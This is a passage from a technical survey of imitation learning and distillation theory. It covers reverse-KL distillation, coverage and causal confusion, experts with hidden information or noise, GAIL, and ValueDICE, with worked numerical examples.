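Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, so misspecification is the normal case. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study a popular alternative to log loss that swaps the order of the KL divergence:

D_KL(P_π‖P_E) instead of D_KL(P_E‖P_π).

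The expectation is now over episodes the student generates. The objective penalises the student for doing things the teacher would rarely do, but only mildly for omitting things the teacher does.

Suppose the earlier driver still avoids an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1 equally often, but now with a little spread around each angle. Minimising log loss, and therefore the usual forward KL divergence, fits a wide bell curve centred on 0. Minimising reverse KL divergence fits a narrow curve around either −1 or +1. The reverse KL divergence is then about log 2, or 0.69, because the student's density is twice the expert's wherever the student steers. This student loses the expert's variety but avoids the obstacle.

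When the misspecification is mild, forward and reverse KL lead to nearly the same limit. In the two-state example with a single p, forward KL averages the expert's probabilities, while reverse KL averages their log odds. At q = 0.1, the limits are 0.720 for forward KL and 0.721 for reverse KL. At q = 0.9, they are 0.633 and 0.634.

### How online training can keep the worse student

Liu and colleagues show that a common online procedure can fail even with only two students to choose from and two steps. The procedure runs the current student, gets the teacher's action probabilities in the states the student reached, and picks the next student to match them. It uses data the student generates because reverse KL is an average over the student's own episodes.

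Episodes start in state X or Y with equal probability. Action a1 in X leads to state U, while any other action in X, and any action in Y, leads to state V. The table gives the probability of a1 in each state for one version of this construction.

| Policy | X | Y | U | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.000000002 | 0.5 |
| Better student | 0.0067 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
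| Worse student | 0.99995 | 0.0067 | 0.000000002 | 0.5 |

The better student is badly wrong in U but rarely goes there. The worse student does the opposite of the teacher in X, which takes it to U, where it matches the teacher perfectly. The reverse KL divergence from the teacher is 0.071 for the better student and 2.5 for the worse one.

Now suppose training starts with the worse student. In nearly every episode that begins in X, it moves on to U. Its loss in such an episode is 5, from its mistake in X. The better student's loss on the same states is 20, from the mistake it would make in U. In episodes that begin in Y, the worse student has no loss and the better one has a very small loss. The better student therefore has the higher loss in both kinds of episode, so the procedure keeps the worse one.

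Only an episode that goes from X to V would favour the better student, and the worse student produces one about every 44,000 episodes. Averaging the plain reverse-KL loss over all the data does not help either, because on the worse student's episodes the better student's average loss is 10 and the worse student's is 2.5. Liu and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for a broad family of per-state losses, including forward KL, mixtures of the two directions and clipped versions, when training starts from a randomly chosen student and runs for a limited number of episodes.

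To fix this, they reweight each state by how likely the candidate student would have been to reach it, relative to the student that generated the episode, and cap the weight at 1. The transition probabilities cancel, so computing the weight requires only the two students' action probabilities. They also cap each episode's total loss at 1. With these changes, the better student's mistake in U in the example counts for 0.0067 instead of 20, and the worse student's mistake in X counts for 1.

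### When the teacher's own episodes are enough

Data from the teacher alone can be enough to choose the better student. In the example, the teacher's episodes rarely reach U, and the students' average losses on them are 0.071 and 2.5, so picking the lower loss selects the better student immediately. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all the teacher's action probabilities are available in each state, it is enough to add up the reverse KL divergences along each teacher episode, cap each total at 1, and choose the student with the lowest average.

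The result has an approximation factor of order B, where B limits how unevenly a student's divergence is spread over its episodes. If the total divergence along an episode never exceeds 20, then B = 20 suffices. No method, online or offline, can improve on this order in general without more data. Leaving out the cap can raise the factor to about B², because the teacher may visit states that a good student would never reach but where the student's loss would be very large.

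Offline data can even be better than online data when the teacher reveals only the probability of the action actually taken. A student that tries actions itself may need many attempts to find the one the teacher prefers, whereas the teacher's episodes show that action directly. In the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, the online learner can need more episodes by a factor as large as the number of actions. For offline learning with this limited feedback, Liu and colleagues use another estimator from Rohatgi and colleagues, a form of log loss that averages the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each whole episode before taking the log. They also need the stronger assumption that no student makes any episode vastly more likely than the teacher does.

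These guarantees can still depend on the horizon, because B can grow in proportion to H. They are also purely theoretical so far, as Liu and colleagues leave practical versions and experiments to future work. The corrected online algorithm keeps a separate weight for every policy in the class, which is impossible when the policies are large neural networks.

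## When the demonstrations do not reveal the expert's policy

Even with a sound loss and a rich policy class, a learner can fail to recover the expert's policy because of gaps or errors in the demonstrations. They may contain few or no examples of the states the learner will reach, leave out something the expert saw, or include actions the expert did not intend.

### States that only the learner reaches

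If the learner has unlimited data and its policy class contains the expert's policy, gaps in coverage are harmless because the learner never leaves the expert's states. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this the easy regime. Coverage matters when some error rate ε remains, for example because of misspecification. In that case, they classify problems by C, the largest value of the density ratio d_π(s)/d_E(s), which compares how often the learner and the expert visit state s.

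In the hard regime, C is infinite because the learner reaches states the expert never visits. The extra cost can then grow like H²ε, and in general only further queries to the expert can prevent this. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the expert occasionally visits every state the learner will reach, so C is finite and cloning costs at most HCuε more than the expert. (As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over.)

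Suppose an expert driver spends 0.1% of steps on the hard shoulder and a cloned policy spends 2% there. If no other state has a higher ratio of the cloned policy's share of steps to the expert's, C is 20. With H = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the bound is 2, compared with 10 for H²ε. If the learner's error rate were ε in the states it visits, the bound would be 0.1.

Spencer and colleagues aim for this lower figure with a family of algorithms called ALICE. One version weights each recorded step by the density ratio, so steps on the hard shoulder count 20 times as much. Under misspecification, the weighting changes which policy minimises the loss. ALICE needs no new input from the expert, but it needs a simulator to find out where the learner goes. Each new policy changes the weights, so the algorithm alternates between running the policy and refitting it.

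Many standard benchmarks are in the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, Spencer and colleagues' cloned policies scored 5,349 in Walker2d (the expert scored 5,496) and 3,258 in Hopper, a one-legged robot (the expert scored 3,554). They conclude that researchers cannot use such benchmarks to tell whether a more elaborate method fixes the errors that cloning makes on real robots.

### Asking for help when models disagree

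A learner that can ask the expert to act can fill gaps in the demonstrations as they arise. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the learner has one endless episode rather than many independent ones. The learner starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the expert acts.

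At each step, the learner considers only the candidates with substantial weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability. For example, if two candidates remain and brake at an amber light with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the learner brakes with probability 0.6, carries on with probability 0.3 and asks the expert with probability 0.1. In an unfamiliar situation the candidates tend to disagree more, so the learner asks more often.

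The guarantee assumes that the list contains the expert's policy, with some prior weight w. It also depends on a cut-off α, which should be well below w. A candidate stays under consideration if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all candidates that are at least as likely. The expert's policy then survives every cut with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, the learner's action probabilities converge to the expert's. Write θ_t for the probability of asking at step t, and |A| for the number of actions. Then

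E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A|(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking tends to zero, although the learner may never stop asking. Cohen and colleagues also show that if an event is sufficiently unlikely when the expert acts throughout, it stays unlikely when the learner acts. This requires the environment and the expert to respond to an action in the same way, regardless of who chose it.

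In their toy example, an assistant learns to pick restaurant features for three fussy clients from 531,441 candidate policies. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involve a request, the learner asked the expert about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. If all candidates start with equal weight, the bound above is about 10^50, which is too large to help predict the number of questions. The theorem establishes convergence in the limit, but the evidence that the learner seldom asks the expert comes from the simulation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α requires an estimate of w, and that in many applications no list will contain the expert's exact policy.

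### The brake light

Sometimes the recordings contain everything the expert used, but a misleading shortcut fits them almost as well as the expert's policy does. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. If the driver brakes for 50 consecutive frames in every 1,000, a policy that repeats the previous action is right on 998 of every 1,000 frames, but it never starts braking when it drives by itself.

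de Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving task in which networks that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than networks that did not. When they drove, however, they had 6.5 collisions on average, against 3.4 for the others. de Haan and colleagues attribute such failures to the learner mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. Their remedy trains one network to work with any subset of the inputs, then finds the right subset by asking the expert or by measuring reward.

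Spencer and colleagues object that nothing is hidden in this example. The recordings include the first frame of each stop, when the pedestrian is visible and the light is still off. With unlimited data and a sufficiently rich policy class, cloning would learn to brake on that frame, so they attribute the failure to limited data or misspecification. They are right about the unlimited-data case, as long as such frames occur. If the light were on in every recorded frame with a pedestrian, there would be a coverage problem, and no amount of such data could separate the two explanations.

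### When the expert sees more than the learner

Past actions can mislead the learner even with unlimited data if the expert has information that the recordings leave out. Developers often create this situation deliberately. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study a common method in which a simulator gives the expert the complete state, and the learner has to imitate the expert from partial observations.

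This example is a two-button version of a game from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021). In each episode one button is correct, and only the expert knows which. At every step, the expert presses the correct button with probability 0.9. A light then turns green for a correct press and red for a wrong one, but it shows the wrong color 20% of the time. The learner's policy can use all the presses and lights so far.

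At the first step the learner has no information, so it presses a button at random. Suppose it presses button 2 and the light turns red. What this implies depends on who pressed the button.

| Who pressed button 2 | Evidence from the press | Evidence from the red light | Probability that button 1 is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The expert | 9 to 1 for button 2 | 4 to 1 for button 1 | 0.31 |
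| The learner, at random | None | 4 to 1 for button 1 | 0.80 |

A cloned policy has only seen histories in which the expert pressed the buttons, so it applies the first row to its own press. It therefore presses button 2 again with probability 0.65, whereas the correct inference gives 0.26. After ten presses of button 2 and ten red lights, the clone's odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of button 2, while the correct odds are about a million to 1 in favour of button 1.

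This clone exactly minimises the population log loss among policies that use the history, so no such policy predicts held-out recordings better. Ortega and colleagues note that no amount of data or model expressiveness removes the bias. The earlier argument that log loss fits whole episodes fails here because the transition probabilities no longer cancel. For example, after the first press, the light is green with probability 0.74 if the expert made the press but only 0.5 if the learner did.

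To avoid the mistake, the learner must treat only the lights that follow its presses as evidence, not the presses themselves. An online learner can learn this rule if the expert labels the learner's own histories. When the learner has pressed button 2 at random and seen red, the expert would next press button 1 with probability 0.74, and the learner can recover that probability by minimizing log loss on those labels.

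An offline learner instead needs assumptions about what the expert knew. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible when the learner and expert observe different things, such as when a driver hears horns but the recordings contain only video. Another option is to give the expert less information. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) uses theory and experiments in robotics and video games to argue that what the expert can see affects how well a cloned policy handles new tasks.

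### A sharp boundary between success and failure

The clone's performance depends on the two error rates and can drop abruptly when they change. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated the game with five buttons and 2,000 steps, running 100 trials at each combination of error rates. Their learners computed the relevant probabilities directly, so the results were not affected by a shortage of training data. The online learner, which did not treat its own presses as evidence, matched the expert wherever the lights carried any information. The offline learner matched the expert at some error rates, but a slight change in either rate could leave it repeating its first choice forever, in which case it was right in only one episode in five.

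With two buttons, one can calculate where the boundary lies. Let e be the expert's error rate and o the light's, both below one half. Suppose the offline learner is almost certain of the wrong button. At each step, its own presses add on average

(1 − 2e) log((1 − e)/e)

to the log odds in favour of that button, while the lights subtract

(1 − 2o) log((1 − o)/o).

The amount the presses add is a decreasing function of e, and the amount the lights subtract is the same function of o, so the false belief sustains itself exactly when e is less than o. With e = 0.1 and o = 0.2, the presses add 1.76 and the lights subtract only 0.83. A more accurate expert can therefore produce a worse clone: with o still at 0.2, the learner gets stuck in some episodes when the expert's error rate is 19%, but eventually finds the correct button in every episode when it is 21%. Swamy and colleagues saw the same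 tendency with five buttons, where the offline learner tolerated less reliable lights when the expert made more mistakes.

The sharp transition is an experimental result. The theorems concern the average reward per step as the episode grows longer, and "consistent" here means that this average matches the expert's. The gap for online learners depends only on the error that remains late in the episode, while the bound for offline learners adds up the errors from every step. This difference can matter even with no hidden information, as in an example with a cliff that works like the ditch in the earlier driving example. A learner that steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t has a 1% chance of surviving 99 steps. The online guarantee also requires that the history eventually make the hidden information clear and that the learner be able to recover from early mistakes.

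Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated robots that had to run at a speed known only to the expert. Giving cloned policies the last five steps of history made them perform worse on average, while policies trained with DAgger showed no comparable decline.

Language models can make the same mistake with text. In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a model is uncertain who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats the name in its own answer as evidence and assigns it a higher probability when it names the author again. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own successful runs removes this kind of error, but the procedure converges to an optimal policy, which may not be the expert's.

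### Experts who slip

Cloning an expert who sometimes slips recovers, as mentioned earlier, only a mixture of the intended policy and the noise. Sriraman and colleagues write this mixture as

π_η = (1 − η)π_E + ην,

where π_E is now the intended policy, η the noise rate and ν the distribution of slips. Suppose a driver intends to brake at 70% of amber lights but tosses a coin 10% of the time. The recorded share of braking tends to 0.68. A learner that knows η and ν can solve 0.68 = 0.9p + 0.05 and recover p = 0.7. Without that knowledge, it cannot rule out a driver who intends to brake at 68% of lights and never slips.

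For whole policies, the correction replaces π(a|s) in the log loss with (1 − η)π(a|s) + ην(a|s). If the class contains the intended policy, the squared Hellinger distance between its episodes and the learner's is then at most of order

(1 + ηκ)(1 − η)^(−(H+2)) log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here κ limits how much more probable an action can be under the noise than under the policies being compared, and it equals 1 for deterministic policies. Without this limit, the error bound shrinks only like 1/√n. The corrected method is consistent for any fixed horizon, but it may need an enormous number of recordings. With η = 0.1, the power of 1 − η is about 240 for 50 steps and about 10^23 for 500 steps.

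The road with a ditch shows where the exponential growth comes from. If every slip puts the car in the ditch, only about one recording in 175 reaches step 50 without a slip. A learner that follows the intended policy is always still on the road at step 50, so it needs to know what to do there. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid exponential growth with the horizon, even if the intended policy is deterministic and the learner knows the noise.

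If an online learner asks the noisy expert about the states it reaches itself, a slip spoils one label without changing the rest of the episode. Their algorithm NAIL reaches an expected squared distance of ε after a number of rounds of order

H² log|Π| / ((1 − η)²ε²).

This is polynomial in the horizon, but it is not always smaller than the offline guarantee. For deterministic policies with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the online guarantee becomes better only when the horizon reaches about 110 steps.

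A second algorithm has a much stronger guarantee for deterministic intended policies, and it does not require the noise to be known. If the noise rate is at most α and no single slip has probability above ρ under ν, the algorithm needs on the order of log|Π|/(ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²) rounds, regardless of the horizon. With α and ρ both 0.1, the noise multiplies the number of rounds by only about 1.26. The theorem requires α(1 + ρ) < 1, which ensures that the intended action is always the expert's most probable one.

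A clone can also learn noise that persists from step to step. If a gust of wind pushes a car sideways for several seconds, the car's recent movements help predict the next push, so a clone that uses the history learns to reproduce the wind's effect along with the expert's driving. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) addresses this with instrumental variables, a statistical technique for separating a real influence from correlated noise.

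Sriraman and colleagues tested their approach on a small language model that adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each running total. The noisy expert made a mistake with probability 0.2 at each step and produced only random output after its first mistake, so about one recorded chain in 1,000 was free of mistakes. With a clean expert, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest. With the noisy expert, cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing after more than a million interactions, while two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. In standard distillation, the student samples its own text and the teacher scores it. The NAIL versions instead have the student always take its most probable next step when generating text, which avoids the random mistakes that sampling introduces.

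The other test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a student of 270 million parameters and a teacher of one billion. Sampling the teacher's answers at a high temperature, which makes them more random, cut the teacher's accuracy from 60% to zero. Only the version of NAIL that minimises reverse KL divergence then taught the student to solve any problems. That version uses both the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order. Standard distillation with reverse KL uses the same probabilities and still failed, so the way the student generated its text mattered too.

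## Matching the states a policy visits

Distribution matching looks for a policy whose joint distribution over visited states and actions, d_π(s,a), equals the expert's. Unlike behavioural cloning, it therefore accounts for where the learner's own actions lead. In driving, for example, a learner that spends 2% of its time on the hard shoulder matches the expert poorly if the expert is almost never there, even if the learner drives well on the road.

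### One distribution, one policy

The theory is simplest for episodes that never end, in which step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. This is like restarting the environment with probability 1 − γ after every step. Let p_0 be the distribution of starting states. Every visitation distribution then satisfies the flow equations,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ)p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) for every s.

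In words, the share of time spent in a state equals the rate of arrivals, whether from restarts or from other states. Conversely, any non-negative d that satisfies these equations is the visitation distribution of some policy, and that policy is unique on the states with positive probability under d. Here is the proof.

1. Let d(s) = Σ_a d(s,a), and set π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s) wherever d(s) is positive. Elsewhere, choose any action probabilities.
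2. Then d(s′,a′) = d(s′)π(a′|s′) in every state, so the flow equations become d(s) = (1 − γ)p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_π(s|s′)d(s′), where P_π(s|s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under π. The true distribution d_π(s) satisfies the same equations.
3. Subtracting, the difference e(s) = d(s) − d_π(s) satisfies e(s) = γ Σ_{s′} P_π(s|s′)e(s′). Taking absolute values and summing over s gives Σ|e| ≤ γ Σ|e|. Since γ is below 1, e is zero everywhere, so d is the visitation distribution of π.
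4. If another policy π′ has the same distribution, then d(s)π′(a|s) = d(s)π(a|s), so π′ agrees with π wherever d(s) is positive.

*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) assumes that episodes can start in any state, which makes the policy unique everywhere. Without that assumption, the policy can take any action in a state with zero mass, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes. The definition of consistency also excludes those states, so a policy that matches d_E(s,a) exactly counts as recovering the expert's policy.

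A near match is also informative. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

D_KL(d_E‖d_π) = Σ_s d_E(s) log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) + Σ_s d_E(s) D_KL(π_E(·|s)‖π(·|s)),

where the left-hand side compares distributions over state-action pairs. The last term is the excess log loss of behavioural cloning. The other term compares the visited states, and it is never negative and is zero at the expert. Adding it to the cloning loss therefore leaves the minimum at the expert if the policy class contains the expert's policy. Under misspecification, it can change which policy wins. In the two-state example it has no effect, because every policy spends a fraction q of its time in s2.

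### Discriminators

The learner has samples from the expert but no formula for d_E, so GAIL, Ho and Ermon's algorithm, trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. It runs the current policy, updates the discriminator on the new pairs, and then uses reinforcement learning to move the policy towards pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

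Suppose the learner in the two-state example has θ = 0 and q is 1/2. It spends 0.25 of its time on (s1, a2), where the expert spends 0.366. The best discriminator gives this pair a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.366) = 0.41 of coming from the learner. For (s1, a1), which the learner visits too often, the probability is 0.65. GAIL uses the log of this probability as a cost, so a2 has a lower cost than a1 in s1, and the policy correctly shifts towards a2.

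With an unrestricted discriminator, this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two visitation distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat GAIL and many other methods as versions of one game,

min_π max_{f∈F} E_π[f(s,a)] − E_{π_E}[f(s,a)],

where F is a set of functions and each expectation is an average over the pairs that a policy visits. They call this moment matching. If F contains the true reward function, a policy that matches every f in F earns as much as the expert.

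Recovering the expert's policy also requires a discriminator class F rich enough to separate the policies in the policy class, and a larger policy class needs a richer F. Suppose F only measures how often the learner takes a2, whatever the state. The expert's overall rate is 0.677, but a lookup table that takes a2 every time in s1 and 35% of the time in s2 has the same rate, so F cannot separate the two. For the one-parameter policies π_θ, however, the rate rises with θ, so only θ = 1 matches. Ho and Ermon similarly note that older methods with a few hand-designed features generally do not recover the expert's policy unless someone chooses the features very carefully.

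### What matching costs

GAIL needs new episodes from every version of the policy. Swamy and colleagues compare it with two alternatives based on the long-run value of each action. Below, ε is the error that remains in each game, and u is again the largest drop in total reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over.

| What the game compares | What it needs | Largest reward gap, up to constants | Example |
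| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards in the learner's episodes | The environment | εH | GAIL |
| Action values in the expert's states | Recordings only | εH² | Behavioural cloning |
| Action values in the learner's states | The environment and the expert | εuH | DAgger |

The three values of ε are not comparable. Suppose a learner drives into the ditch with probability p on the first step and is otherwise perfect. In its own episodes, its expected loss is about p per step, so ε is p and the bound is pH. In the expert's states, it errs with probability p on only one of the H steps, so ε is p/H and the bound is again pH. The policy and its reward gap are the same in both cases, but guaranteeing that gap requires a much smaller error in the offline game.

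Matching the states the learner itself visits is also a harder optimisation problem than cloning. If each of 30 steps offers two actions and every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a deterministic learner has to search about a billion sequences, while cloning considers 30 separate choices between two actions.

### Entropy bonuses and inverse reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon's full objective subtracts λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. As with weight decay, a fixed λ moves the limit, but shrinking λ to zero as demonstrations accumulate avoids this. In the two-state example with q = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, the minimum moves from θ = 1 to about 0.83, which lowers the probability of a2 in s1 from 0.73 to 0.70. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

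Entropy does no such harm in inverse reinforcement learning when the learner can choose any cost function without penalty. Ho and Ermon show that this problem is equivalent to maximising entropy subject to d_π = d_E. Only the expert's policy satisfies that constraint in the visited states, so the entropy bonus cannot change the solution there. The fitted costs rise on state-action pairs the learner visits more often than the expert and fall on those it visits less often, until the visit frequencies match.

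### With finitely many demonstrations

A policy trained to match the recorded state frequencies is also trained to match their random fluctuations. An example adapted from *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can go wrong. Each episode starts in the left or right lane with equal probability. On the first step, the agent can either stay in its lane or make the environment draw a new lane at random. The expert always chooses the random draw. The lane never changes after the first step.

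By chance, 55 of 100 recordings end up in the left lane. A learner that matches this proportion stays in the left lane in 20% of the episodes that start there, which the expert never does. Staying adds a mismatch on the first step but removes one from every later step, so it reduces the total mismatch in episodes of four or more steps. If the right lane earns a reward of 1 on each later step, the learner loses about 5 in reward over 100 steps. Behavioral cloning recovers the expert's policy from one example in each lane.

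The matching learner is still consistent, because the fluctuations shrink like 1/√N with N demonstrations. But its reward gap shrinks no faster than H/√N in such environments. Replay estimation smooths the target before matching. It runs a cloned policy in a simulator, keeps the simulated visits as long as the policy stays in states where the expert's action is well known, and uses the recorded frequencies for the rest. In the example, the simulated split between the lanes is close to even. The method extends the idea behind MIMIC-MD beyond lookup tables, with the same worst-case dependence on H and N.

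Matching can also do much better than its worst case. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* considers environments where a wrong action leads to a permanently bad state, like the ditch. In these environments, matching total variation distance has a gap of order min{1, √(|S|/N)} at any horizon. With 100 states, 10,000 demonstrations and 1,000 steps, this is 0.1, ignoring constants. In the worst environments, the same method's gap is 100, while the cloning bound is no better than the maximum loss of 1,000. The ditch helps because a wrong turn changes the state distribution at every later step, which can reveal the right action even in a state missing from the demonstrations. This information isn't available when actions never change the state.

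GAIL's early experiments probably overstated its advantage over cloning. On a simulated humanoid robot, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But Ho and Ermon kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each episode, which, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking ValueDice*, leaves gaps in the states the cloned policy learns from. These simulated environments are also nearly deterministic, with little variation in the starting state, so a cloned policy trained on a complete episode can retrace it without leaving familiar states. With weight decay, cloning from one complete episode nearly matched the expert on several such tasks.

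Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank like 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for the excess KL divergence over whole episodes when rewards are weighted sums of known features. The learned policy converges to the expert's only if the expert maximises one of these rewards plus the entropy bonus. Otherwise, as with log loss, it converges to the expert's KL projection onto the policy class. With a finite set of actions, an expert that meets this condition gives every action positive probability, so a deterministic expert never does so exactly.

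In the two-state example, a single feature worth 1 for (s1, a2), 1/2 for (s2, a2) and 0 otherwise generates exactly the policies π_θ. If the feature is instead worth 1 for a2 in both states, the learner must give a2 the same probability in both, and the limit at q = 1/2 is again 0.68. Even with the right feature, inverse reinforcement learning is slightly noisier than cloning in this example. With 10,000 recorded pairs, the standard error of θ is 0.032, compared with 0.028 for cloning, because chance variation in the number of visits to s1 affects the feature's average. Inverse reinforcement learning makes sense when the expert's reward is simple but its policy is hard to describe directly.

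### Deriving ValueDICE

An offline learner has no samples from d_π. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, nevertheless found a way to keep d_π in the objective. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from a standard formula for the KL divergence:

D_KL(d_π‖d_E) = max_x { E_{d_π}[x(s,a)] − log E_{d_E}[e^{x(s,a)}] }.

The maximum is at x = log(d_π/d_E), plus any constant. The recordings can supply the second expectation but not the first, so Kostrikov and colleagues write x in terms of another function ν:

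x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state and π draws a′ in s′. Think of x as a fee at each step. Then ν(s,a) is the expected discounted total of the fees from that pair onwards, and the average fee under d_π is (1 − γ) times the expected total at the start:

E_{d_π}[x(s,a)] = (1 − γ)E[ν(s_0,a_0)].

This is the flow equations in another form. As Sun and colleagues show, one can derive it by multiplying both sides of the flow equations by the policy's action probabilities and by ν, then summing. The objective becomes

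min_π max_ν { (1 − γ)E[ν(s_0,a_0)] − log E_{d_E}[exp(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)])] }.

Estimating the objective requires only starting states, recorded transitions and the policy's action probabilities, yet its value at the best ν equals the divergence from the true d_π.

The derivation requires the log ratio of d_π to d_E to be bounded, so the expert must sometimes visit every state-action pair that the learner visits. It also requires episodes that never end. Sun and colleagues show that stopping after T steps leaves an extra term of size (1 − γ)γ^T E[ν(s_T,a_T)]. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is negligible after 1,000 steps but is 0.37 if a robot falls over after 100. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports that ValueDICE learned well from one source of demonstrations and worse from others, and links this to the assumption of a stationary distribution.

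When other transitions are available, ValueDICE can mix them into both distributions, usually with a weight of 0.1. This does not move the exact minimum, because if the two mixtures are equal, subtracting the shared part leaves d_π = d_E. Sun and colleagues object that the mixed divergence is only a lower bound on the original, so minimising it need not recover the expert. Their objection does not hold for an exact minimum, but they are right that a small mixed divergence is weaker evidence of a good match.

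### Biased gradients

Training estimates the objective from small batches of recordings, and the log of a batch average is too low on average. Suppose e^x is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The log of its mean is log 5, or 1.61, but the average log is 1.10 with batches of one and 1.35 with batches of two. The gradients are biased too. This bias depends on the batch size, so collecting more demonstrations does not remove it. A second bias comes from using the one recorded next state in place of an average inside the exponential. Larger batches do not remove this second bias, but it vanishes if transitions and the policy's actions are deterministic.

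Biases of this kind could make a method inconsistent, but under ideal conditions these do not. In any batch, the log of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. The expected batch objective is therefore at most

Σ_s d_E(s) Σ_a ν(s,a)(π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)),

where the flow equations for d_E have collected all the terms into the expert's states. At π = π_E this expression is zero for every ν, so no ν can push the objective above zero. For any policy that differs from the expert's in a visited state, setting ν to a small multiple of π − π_E makes the objective positive, because the gap between the two expressions shrinks faster than the multiple does. The minimum therefore stays at the expert, provided that ν is unrestricted, the policy class contains the expert's policy and training solves the game. Kostrikov and colleagues found the biased gradients good enough in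 practice.

The linear expression is also useful as an objective. Swamy and colleagues minimise a version of it, with limits on ν, in their algorithm AdVIL. This objective has no log to cause bias, and in their experiments AdVIL learned policies as good as ValueDICE's with about a tenth of the computation.

### ValueDICE and behavioural cloning

That expression compares actions only in the expert's states, which is why Swamy and colleagues put ValueDICE in the same class as cloning. Li and colleagues prove in part, for lookup tables, that the two also coincide on a finite set of recordings. With γ = 0 and every recorded state treated as a starting state, ValueDICE compares π with the recorded action proportions in each state, and cloning's solution is optimal. They have no proof for ValueDICE when γ > 0, but they study a related method that matches visitation distributions by their total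 absolute difference. They prove that, given one demonstration, cloning's policy is that method's only offline optimum. Their explanation is that, whatever the objective, recordings of the expert don't show how to act in unvisited states.

Kostrikov and colleagues reported that ValueDICE beat cloning offline with a single demonstration. Li and colleagues attribute the difference largely to regularisation, because cloning with weight decay did about as well as ValueDICE, and ValueDICE did poorly without its own regulariser. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already given cloning the same regulariser as ValueDICE, so a missing regulariser cannot explain their result. Li and colleagues also made the cloned policy deterministic, having found that learning the spread of its actions through shared network layers hurt performance. The original gap may therefore come as much from how the cloned policy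 was built as from the loss.

In a further test, Li and colleagues kept only one in every 20 steps of the demonstrations. ValueDICE then failed even when it could interact with the environment, while an older matching algorithm still worked. Since both methods are designed to match the same distribution, they attribute ValueDICE's failure to its optimisation.

### Real and fitted state distributions

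Whatever its practical problems, ValueDICE's objective contains the real d_π. Changing the policy changes d_π only through the environment's transitions, and d_π equals d_E when the policy is the expert's. The state term in the chain rule therefore cannot move the minimum away from the expert.

Fitting a model of the visited states need not break this link. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues) fits a density to the expert's state-action pairs and uses it as a reward for reinforcement learning. This density approximates d_E, which does not depend on the learner's policy, and the learner's visits still come from the environment.

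The link does fail if the objective replaces d_π(s) with a model p_θ(s) that is merely a function of the policy's parameters, as in energy-based distribution matching, the method of Jarrett and colleagues. In the two-state example, p_θ(s2) could change with θ even though the true share of time in s2 stays at q, because the flow equations don't constrain the model. The model may then fit the recorded states best at a θ other than the expert's.

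## Energy-based distribution matching: the method and its results

Jarrett and colleagues designed energy-based distribution matching (EDM) for offline learners. EDM adds one term to the cloning loss. This term fits a model of the states the expert visits, and the model has no parameters of its own because the policy network's outputs define it.

### The motive and three requirements

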